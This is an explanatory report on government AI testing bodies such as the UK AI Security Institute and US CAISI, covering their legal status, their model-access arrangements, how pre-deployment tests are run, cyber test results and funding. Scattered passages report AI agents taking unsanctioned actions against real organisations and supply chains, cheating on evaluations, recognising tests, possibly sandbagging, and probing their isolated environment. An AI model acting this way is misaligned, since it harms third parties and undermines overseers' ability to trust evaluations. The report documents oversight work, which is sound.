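# Government AI safety testing bodies: their legal status and what they disclose about tests before release

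## What government testing bodies are and what statutory status means

A government AI testing body is a public body that evaluates advanced AI models for a government. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The European Union, South Korea, Japan and several other countries have bodies that do similar work. Some of these bodies are based on an Act of the legislature and others on a decision by ministers or a president. Most can test an unreleased model only if the company that built it agrees.

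Governments set up these bodies because companies know far more about their own models than anyone else does. A developer knows what data went into training, which safety problems came up and how the model performed in internal tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats this information gap as one of the basic difficulties of managing AI risk. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that made them, and that nobody outside could verify the results.

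To test an AI model itself, a government needs skilled staff and access to the model. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the responsible department had one AI researcher when the institute's chair joined the UK government in June 2023. Eleven months later, the institute had more than thirty technical researchers. Hiring could not secure access to models before their release, because until then the developer alone decides who may use them.

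The models at issue are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) describes them as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model that met that description in 2023 would be far below the frontier now.

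A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's capabilities or safeguards before public release. Testers might measure how much the model can help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. They might also try to get around its safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals and filters. If testers find a weak safeguard before release, the developer can still repair it or hold the model back.

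Access is voluntary when the developer grants it by agreement and can withdraw it. This is the usual arrangement in Britain and the United States. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that even the framework the White House completed in August 2026 for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary.

The weakness of the arrangement became clear in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, a story also carried by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Access returned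 after 17 days, write Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, who stress that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models. The reporting does not suggest that either company was in a dispute with AISI. The request came from the government of the country where both companies are based, so voluntary access can depend on that government as well as on the developer.

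### Origins at Bletchley Park and Seoul

The British institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023 and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. It became an institute around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They said that developers of frontier models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and they agreed to develop "relevant public sector capability".

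On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the European Union, this time without China, went further in a meeting with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records their agreement that it is important to work together on testing the next generation of models before and after deployment. Governments "plan" to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances", and external evaluations are to follow the local legal framework. The agreement does not commit any company to submit a particular model for testing by a particular date, or any government to legislate.

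The American institute dates from the same week. In *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the U.S. Department of Commerce placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that has long developed technical standards. The institute was meant to support work that President Biden had assigned to the department by executive order a few days earlier. Congress had not passed a law to create it. Japan set up its own institute in February 2024.

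*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together as technical government institutions with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. All three organised their research, standards work and international cooperation around evaluations, but they differed widely in funding and output. Britain had committed about £100 million up to 2030, compared with $10 million for the American institute in 2024–25. As of October 2024, only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations, and the Japanese institute had announced that it would not do its own research and development.

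Araujo and colleagues saw the institutes' lack of regulatory powers as mostly an advantage. Small expert bodies could recruit well, move quickly and avoid the political fights that come with authority over a large industry. But they also thought that government status had probably helped the institutes negotiate access, since companies that refused to cooperate risked stronger enforcement later. These two views are in tension, because if developers give access to their models partly to head off a law, they should become less willing once a law looks unlikely.

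The model spread after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), ten countries and the European Union commended the creation of government-backed institutes and said they aimed to link them in a network. The leaders' accompanying Seoul Declaration (also published by the UK government) supported efforts to create or expand safety institutes and other institutions, "including supervisory bodies". That wording allowed for bodies with authority over companies but did not require anyone to create one.

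The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

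### What a statute can provide

Proposals to put a testing body "on a statutory footing" can mean very different things. In the strict sense, a body has a statutory footing when an Act of the legislature sets out its existence and functions. A statutory power is a legal power to require something, such as access to a model, information or a halt to its release. A body can have the footing without any power to compel. It helps to separate four things that an Act might provide:

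- a permanent body with set functions;
- a power to obtain models and information;
- a power to delay or stop a release;
- rules on what the body must publish and what it must keep secret.

Permanence is the most modest of these. Ministers or a president who create a body by their own decision can usually rename, redirect or close it the same way. Closing a body established by an Act normally takes another Act, so the legislature gets a vote. An Act offers less protection against slow decline, because a government can keep the body but cut its budget.

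A power to obtain models and information would directly address outside evaluators' lack of knowledge. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), they rarely if ever receive training data, access to a model's internal workings, the chain of thought (the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers) or even basic documentation of how the developer trained it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), published the same month, cites recent evaluations in which testers did see the reasoning. But it also found that evaluators typically get days rather than weeks with a model, and that they often cannot verify the information they receive.

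The wording of a power to demand information matters because officials can demand only what they know about. Companies use some models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the problem this creates for one US bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require the developers it covers to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. But officials would first need facts about a developer's systems to know whether the bill covers it, and they have no authority to demand those facts. A power to request information therefore probably needs to be paired with a duty on developers to report that a qualifying model exists.

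A power to delay or stop a release is a much larger step, and the British government expressly declined to take it in 2023. The founding paper for its institute said the institute would not designate any system as "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. A testing body without this power can only advise, even if it finds a serious flaw. There is, however, a technical case for the government's caution. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable pre-deployment testing has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A body with the power to block releases would have to make binding decisions on that kind of evidence, and the public might read its approval as a guarantee. But Bengio and colleagues also warn that a government that waits for conclusive data may leave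 society exposed in the meantime.

An Act might require the body to publish its results, or a summary of them, by a certain date. It might also forbid officials to reveal what companies have told them, to preserve commercial confidentiality, which is the legal or contractual protection for business information whose release could harm the company that supplied it. If no Act covers disclosure, it depends on the agreement between the body and the developer and on the country's general law on official information. Information may also be kept secret for safety reasons. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be as transparent as possible about how they test, while accepting that they should withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards.

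Suppose a parliament passes an Act to create a National Model Institute. The Act gives the institute only a board, a chief executive with a five-year term, and the function of testing frontier models and advising ministers. A developer plans to release a new model in June. The institute asks for three weeks with the model, but the developer offers four days, on condition that the institute publishes nothing without its consent. On the third day, the testers find that a slightly reworded request gets the model to guide them through an attack on a water company's control systems. They tell the developer, which fixes part of the problem and releases the model on schedule. When a member of parliament asks what the institute found, the chief executive has to decline to answer. The developer could also legally have refused access altogether. The Act has given the institute a secure legal existence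 but none of the other three things.

Real bodies combine the elements in other ways. AISI is a unit inside a government department and relies on companies' consent. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, has legal powers over developers and a legal duty of confidentiality.

### Regulators, standards bodies and private evaluators

A regulator enforces binding rules, often writes them, and can usually penalise those who break them. A testing body produces findings, and others decide what to do with them. The British government wrote at the outset that its institute "is not a regulator". One organisation can do both jobs, however. Araujo and colleagues identified the AI Office as the only body of its type, in 2024, whose work fed directly into a regulatory process.

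Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, write agreed technical methods. Companies generally follow these by choice unless a law or contract makes them binding. The work is usually slow because many parties have to agree. CAISI is close to standards work because it is part of NIST, and testing bodies elsewhere have moved towards it. In July 2026 their international network completed its first best-practice guidance, written for third-party evaluators. It covers topics such as how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable and draw out a model's full ability during a test.

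Private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models under arrangements with developers and have no public authority. A government body that depends on voluntary access is in a somewhat similar position. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the work of CAISI and AISI alongside that of METR and Apollo as examples of deeper access than outsiders usually get. Governments mainly add secret knowledge. The UK institute's founding paper argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security questions, because the tests draw on sensitive information. It also promised independence from commercial pressure, but critics cited by Araujo and colleagues worried that the institutes' close relations with industry might affect their impartiality.

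Some proposals would blur the line between public and private testing bodies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) discusses private evaluators that would work under an official mandate. It recommends giving them access to information held by the developer, including training data, design methods and error records from before release, and to operating logs and incident reports from organisations that use the system. Under such a scheme, a legislature could give private evaluators a right of access to models without giving one to a government testing body.

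## How a government tests a model before release

The joint US and UK test of OpenAI's o1 model, which was released on 5 December 2024, is one of the best-documented pre-deployment evaluations. The technical report by the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) is detailed enough for readers to follow the test from start to finish.

### From agreement to release

Testing starts with an agreement on what the testers may examine, for how long and in what form. NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the American institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on research, testing and evaluation. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 on hacking, biology, and software and AI development. Each ran its own tests, and they worked together on methods and on interpreting the results.

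OpenAI then gave them an early version of the model for a limited period. This version lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public one, and it had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output. The testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. They warned that a version better adapted to tools might score higher.

Testers also have to decide how much to rely on public tasks. These come with records of human competitors' results that help testers judge difficulty, but they may have been in the model's training data. Private tasks reduce that risk and can represent a particular kind of misuse, though outsiders cannot check them. The American institute used 40 public hacking challenges, while AISI used 15 public and 32 private ones. Both institutes also tested older models for comparison.

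Many of the tests treated o1 as an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of its steps so far. The model replied with a command, and the software ran it in an isolated virtual computer and added the output to the next prompt. In the American hacking tests, the cycle stopped when the model found the answer or had produced 100 messages. Isolation is hard to guarantee. In one of the AI Security Institute's later cyber exercises, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

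Much of the work was finding faults in the tests themselves. Staff first tried preliminary versions on a small set of practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for anything that had held the model back. They fixed what they found and ran the full set. Some problems remained, so they went back to the practice tasks, made more fixes and ran everything again.

The institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before o1's release. They made no recommendation about the release, and they wrote that nobody should read the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe or ready.

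If the developer then repairs a safeguard or trains the model further, the earlier results no longer describe the product exactly, and the testers need to repeat at least part of the work. Under voluntary access, they can do this before release only if the developer gives them the new version. For example, after its first tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the AI Security Institute received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model.

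At release, the developer usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and risks. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) mentions the two institutes' evaluations in one sentence and gives none of their results. The institutes published the results themselves on 18 December, thirteen days after the model came out. OpenAI later said in a survey of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), that it includes outside testers' findings in system cards "where possible and relevant".

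### Kinds of access

The simplest form of access is the interface that customers use. It lets a tester see what an ordinary user could get from the product with its refusals and filters in place. But a failed task is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may have refused the task. Suppose a model completes 5% of a set of hacking tasks through the ordinary interface and 60% with its safeguards off. The 5% is an estimate of what a customer could do without trying to defeat the safeguards, while the 60% is closer to what an attacker could do after bypassing them or stealing the model.

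Testers who want to measure capability ask for a version of the model without safeguards, but their results do not describe the public product. A government needs access to both versions to learn how dangerous a model could be and how well the developer has contained it. The early o1 was between the two, with some safeguards but not the full set.

Testers can read a model's written reasoning to help explain its score. They look for signs that the model solved a task in an unintended way, noticed that it was being tested, or did badly on purpose (sandbagging). This depends on the reasoning being a fair guide to what the model is doing, which may be becoming less true. OpenAI reported a substantial decline in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). The AI Security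 Institute (AISI) has also compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*.

### The main test areas

Cyber tests began with puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges. The tester hides a string of characters, the flag, in a computer system, and the model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve it. A program can check the answer. But *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these puzzles are simpler than real attacks and seldom include anyone watching for intruders. AISI therefore started to build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines. On a range, the model has to get from one machine to the next and recover when a step fails.

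In chemistry and biology, the main concern is whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Testers use question sets to measure the model's knowledge and practical skills, such as interpreting a DNA sequence. AISI also runs human uplift studies, which resemble medical trials. Researchers give some participants access to an AI model and measure whether it improves their performance on a potentially harmful task. Uplift studies probably provide better evidence about real misuse than question sets, but recruiting and supervising participants takes time that testers may not have before a release.

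Tests of autonomy measure how much a model can do without help, for example in software engineering or in improving another AI model. A model with these skills could speed up AI research, but it could also do more damage if it acted against its operators' wishes. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a benchmark for abilities that would let a model copy itself. It has also tested for unwanted behaviour directly, including whether models would sabotage safety research. In September 2026 it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than OpenAI's previous models did.

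To test safeguards, evaluators try different ways of getting help that the model should refuse. They record how often they succeed and how much time and skill they need. Determined experts can often get through eventually, and in February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that worked against the best-defended systems. But a safeguard that takes a team of specialists weeks to get past may still stop most people who would misuse the model.

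### The joint tests of 2024

The British and American institutes published their first joint pre-deployment evaluation on 19 November 2024. Its subject was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been on the market since 22 October. They then used the same model as a comparison in the o1 tests, so US AISI and UK AISI give hacking scores for both:

| Test | o1 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
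|---|---|---|
| American institute, 40 challenges: solved at least once in ten attempts | 45% | 35% |
| American institute, 40 challenges: average success per attempt | 34.5% | 29.8% |
| AISI, "technical non-expert" tasks: solved at least once in ten attempts | 79% | 90% |
| AISI, "cybersecurity apprentice" tasks: solved at least once in ten attempts | 36% | 46% |

Counting a task as solved after one success in ten attempts raises the score considerably. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten. The institutes used this measure for tasks where an attacker could easily check whether an attempt had worked and try again. It is less useful for judging how reliable the model is.

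On the American tasks, o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did. It solved one of those three in every attempt, another in three attempts out of ten and the last only once. The standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, was about eight percentage points for each model, so o1's ten-point lead over Claude was weak evidence that it was better at hacking in general.

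AISI's scores showed the opposite, but the ten-point gap at apprentice level amounts to little more than one of only 13 tasks. AISI defined an apprentice as someone with one to three years of professional experience. (The joint report's overview gives o1's apprentice score as 46%, but the detailed results and the summary on the American institute's website both give 36%.) Only two of AISI's tasks were at expert level and none required the skills of a state-backed team, so the tests could not have shown whether o1 had the most dangerous abilities.

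o1's results outside hacking were unremarkable. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives o1 an average score of 48% on tasks that involved improving a machine-learning model, where 100% meant the best improvement humans had achieved. The best comparison model scored 49%. In AISI's software engineering tests, o1 completed 50% of tasks and the best comparison model completed 67%. On multiple-choice questions about biology research, o1 did about as well as the other models, and it did better with access to specialist software. These biology results come only from the American tests, because AISI withheld its own.

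Specialists from the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the hacking attempts and told the testers how realistic they thought the tasks were. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

*Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, then AISI's director and chief technology officer, reports that AISI had evaluated 16 models by November 2024. In December 2025 AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which draws on two years of evaluations to describe how capabilities have changed. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) stressed that the results came from controlled tests, not real-world use. A trends report helps a government anticipate the next generation of models, but it does not replace results on a particular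 model at the time of its release.

### AISI's cyber tests in 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

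The conditions favoured the attacker. Testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The range had weak security and no defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model did not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary computer network before it reached the industrial part.

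Zero Energy was AISI's attempt at a harder test. It simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research, and took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left a route for the model to find in earlier test networks but left none in this one, so the models had to find weaknesses that the designers had missed.

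AISI ran three OpenAI models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards disabled:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI observed both Astra models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's risk framework.

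Several features of the test limit what can be concluded from it. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold, although the models had no passwords or other credentials. The network had automated security controls, but nobody was monitoring it or responding to attacks. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so it had fewer ways in but also less to search. In the next version, AISI plans to test break-ins from outside separately from attacks that start from a foothold.

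Of the three, GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest example of testing before release. AISI tested it from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, and AISI published its results on 1 December. OpenAI said it had launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cyber requests and extra vetting for users who want broader access. Zero Energy provides no evidence on how well those safeguards work.

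The GPT-5.6 Sol runs almost certainly came after release. OpenAI released that model in July, and AISI began its harder ranges only after the Mythos Preview results in April, so a range that took five months to build could not have been ready by then. The order is less certain for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had rated Critical by September. AISI describes its April work on Mythos Preview as pre-deployment testing, but the results appeared after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too powerful for general release, so it is harder to say whether testing came before or after release.

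### What a result before release can establish

A success is stronger evidence about a model's abilities than a failure. If a model breaks into a network by legitimate means, it can do so under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too little time or poor tools. AISI said GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, a larger budget or different prompts. It described the successful models' results as a floor on their abilities, "not a ceiling".

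Testers have to check even successful runs, because a model may have reached the answer by exploiting a flaw in the test. An automatic marker that looks only for the flag will count such a run as a success. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. To catch cheating, testers have to read the record of what the model did, which is long when a run lasts 15 hours. AISI has released software to help evaluators find the parts that need close attention.

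Testers have little time before a release. The GPT-6.2 Astra test lasted four days and included twelve runs with a median length of more than 15 hours, so AISI must have done several at once. Running attempts in parallel does not help with work that has to happen in order, such as reading a result, correcting a fault and trying again. The o1 test depended on this kind of repetition, and AISI said the time limits prevented it from estimating the upper limit of the model's abilities.

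Test results also depend on how much computing the model can use. AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, in each attempt on its ranges. Performance was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected more computing to improve it further. A well-funded attacker could use more tokens than the testers allowed.

Developers may also keep changing a model after testers have finished. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six on "The Last Ones" could easily be chance. The "Cooling Tower" result is harder to dismiss as chance, because no model had completed that range before. AISI's first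 report had found that Mythos Preview could not complete it, and that finding was out of date within about a month.

Models that recognise tests create a different problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than its predecessor did. Testers can try to make their environments look ordinary, but this is difficult. In April 2026 AISI placed an AI agent in an isolated environment on its own research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

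Tests of how a model chooses to behave lose the most value when the model recognizes that it is being tested. It might follow the rules only because it suspects a test, and the testers would learn little about how it behaves elsewhere. It might also hide an ability by failing on purpose. But recognizing a test cannot give a model hacking skills it lacks, so the Astra models' success on Zero Energy is less in doubt than a reassuring result would be.

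It is still uncertain how the models tested on Zero Energy would perform against real defences. Irregular, a private testing company, reached a more cautious conclusion about one of them, GPT-6 Astra. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The model succeeded in only 52% of Irregular's evasion tests, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets of results may be compatible, since the models AISI tested started with a foothold and had nobody to evade. On this evidence, an alert security team might still stop many attacks by GPT-6 Astra.

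Some sceptics doubt that such tests reveal much about actual harm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes one of their arguments, which is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a reasonable objection to predictions of immediate disaster, but a weaker one to the test results, which measure what a model can do when someone directs it to attack. Whether anyone uses a model to attack successfully also depends on who has access, how well the safeguards work and how quickly defenders repair their systems. US AISI and UK AISI noted in 2024 that better evidence on those points would have to come from watching how people use and misuse models after release.

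## The UK institute: a unit inside government that relies on company consent

AISI is legally part of the British government. It began as a directorate, or internal division, of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In July 2026 the prime minister moved it to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government.

### Creation without an Act

British courts accept that the government can do most of the ordinary things a private person can, such as hire staff, sign contracts and publish research, without an Act of Parliament. Lawyers call these common-law powers because they come from judges' decisions, not legislation. Lawyers disagree about how far the powers extend, but they clearly cover a unit that does research and advises ministers.

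Ministers cannot use common-law powers to impose new duties on anyone. Without an Act to rely on, a minister can ask a company for an early look at its product, as any private person can, but the company can refuse. AISI can therefore make an agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic, but it cannot order either to hand over a model.

AISI also needs money, and only Parliament can authorise government spending. Each year departments submit spending estimates, MPs vote on them, and Parliament passes an Act approving the totals. Those totals cover large areas of a department's work, so MPs can fund AISI for years without voting on its functions.

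AISI's founding document is CP 960, a command paper that the UK government published in November 2023. Command papers are documents that ministers formally present to Parliament. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, presented this one "by Command of His Majesty". Despite that wording, a command paper only announces policy. It does not change the law, and MPs do not have to approve it.

CP 960 gave AISI the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. AISI's three initial functions were to test advanced systems, do safety research, and help governments, companies, researchers and the public exchange information. Companies were to share information "on a voluntary basis". The paper also let AISI adjust its activities as the field changed, provided they stayed within the mission.

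The government considered a larger role for AISI in disclosure. Where no regulator had already done so, AISI might support "a clear process" for companies to give information about their systems to bodies responsible for public safety. Without statutory power, AISI could help design such a process but could not make companies use it.

Ministers still describe AISI in much the same way. In April 2026 an MP or peer asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister and now the minister for AI, replied that AISI's role was to build an evidence base on the risks and inform government decisions (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

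### The new name and the narrower remit

The taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) changed its name once in 2023. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons select committee on science, innovation and technology. Kyle wrote that the new name better reflected AISI's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

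The letter also narrowed AISI's remit. CP 960 had listed AI's effects on society, including biased outputs, discrimination, manipulation and harm to democracy, among AISI's four early testing priorities. Kyle wrote that AISI would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which other parts of the department were handling. At the same time, he created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

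AISI's work on the most extreme risks changed less than its name did. CP 960 had listed loss of human control over AI as a testing priority, and Kyle kept it, warning that dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. AISI also continued to work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which is part of the Ministry of Defence.

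In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on the day of the letter, Kyle (2025) connected this work to the government's economic plans, arguing that Britain could not become a centre for AI and gain the expected prosperity unless it could reduce the risks.

Kyle's letter also shows how much control ministers have over AISI, which he had "instructed" to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". AISI has to follow such an instruction, but the instruction does not oblige companies to cooperate. AISI can download and test an open model without permission because the weights are public, but it needs the developer's agreement to test a closed model before release.

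### Its place in government since July 2026

On 21 July 2026 the government announced that it would break up DSIT, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The next day, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) confirmed that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector use of AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham made these changes as part of a wider reorganisation of departments.

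A government press release of 24 July, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, more specifically places AISI in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines the prime minister's office and the core functions of the Cabinet Office. The office also houses a new AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser. Narayan leads the Taskforce and attends Cabinet.

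The Taskforce reports to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, while Vallance reports directly to the prime minister. The press release gives no reporting line for AISI.

The move could help AISI because its findings have a shorter route to the prime minister and the responsible minister now attends Cabinet. But the Taskforce's job is to spread the use of AI and promote growth, so colleagues in the same office may not welcome bad news about a model. DSIT faced a similar tension, since it had to promote AI while funding research into its dangers. An Act could give AISI some protection, for example by requiring ministers to let it report certain findings directly to Parliament.

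### Money, staff and leadership

AISI's main funding comes from the government's 2025 Spending Review, which set departmental budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that AISI was to receive £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI plan. Highways Magazine reports that the £2 billion covers the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. If AISI's share follows the same timetable, it averages £60 million a year.

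The further £120 million reported before the autumn 2026 Budget is an official figure. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, lists an "additional £120 million investment" in testing, research and technical standards. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) includes the same sum in the package that the Chancellor, John Healey, presented on 28 October.

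The Treasury did not say over how many years AISI would receive the money. If the £120 million covers the same four years as the £240 million, AISI's average rises to £90 million a year. If it covers only the last three, AISI's budget in each of those years would be about £100 million. Both figures assume that the £120 million is entirely on top of the earlier settlement, which is the natural reading of "additional".

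Koopman reports that the Budget also gave £40 million to a separate National Agentic Security Unit, which is meant to detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. AISI already studies how models behave when they escape control, so the two bodies will need to divide the work or share it.

Neither of the government's announcements about AISI's move gives a headcount. The figure of more than thirty technical researchers dates from May 2024 and is too old to be a good guide to the institute's current size.

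AISI's leadership has changed several times. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, was promoted to a senior AI post in DSIT. Adam Beaumont, previously head of AI at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

Henry de Zoete became director in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete had advised the government on AI and helped to set up AISI. Nate Burnikell, who became chief strategy officer at the same time, is an example of continuity below the top post. The official biography *Nate Burnikell* lists earlier roles as head of safety in the original taskforce and later as leader of AISI's research and evaluation teams.

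### What the agreements leave to the companies

AISI does not appear to have published any agreement under which a developer lets it test unreleased models. Outsiders therefore have to work out which decisions the agreements leave to the companies mainly from what has happened in practice.

A developer decides whether AISI gets access to a model. In the first week of September 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's most powerful model before its release but did not receive Anthropic's. The developer also decides which version to provide and for how long. AISI tested an early version of o1, and its test of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted four days. Some agreements may include firmer promises than these examples suggest. But even if Anthropic had promised to submit every major model, it launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI.

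The government's other dealings with the same companies are more public. When the government renamed AISI in 2025, it also signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. In October 2026 the Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would support a new AI biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

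These arrangements could help or hinder testing. A company that wants to sell to the British government has a reason to stay on good terms with AISI, but the government may hesitate to criticise a company publicly or press it for more access if it relies on that company's credits to run a laboratory.

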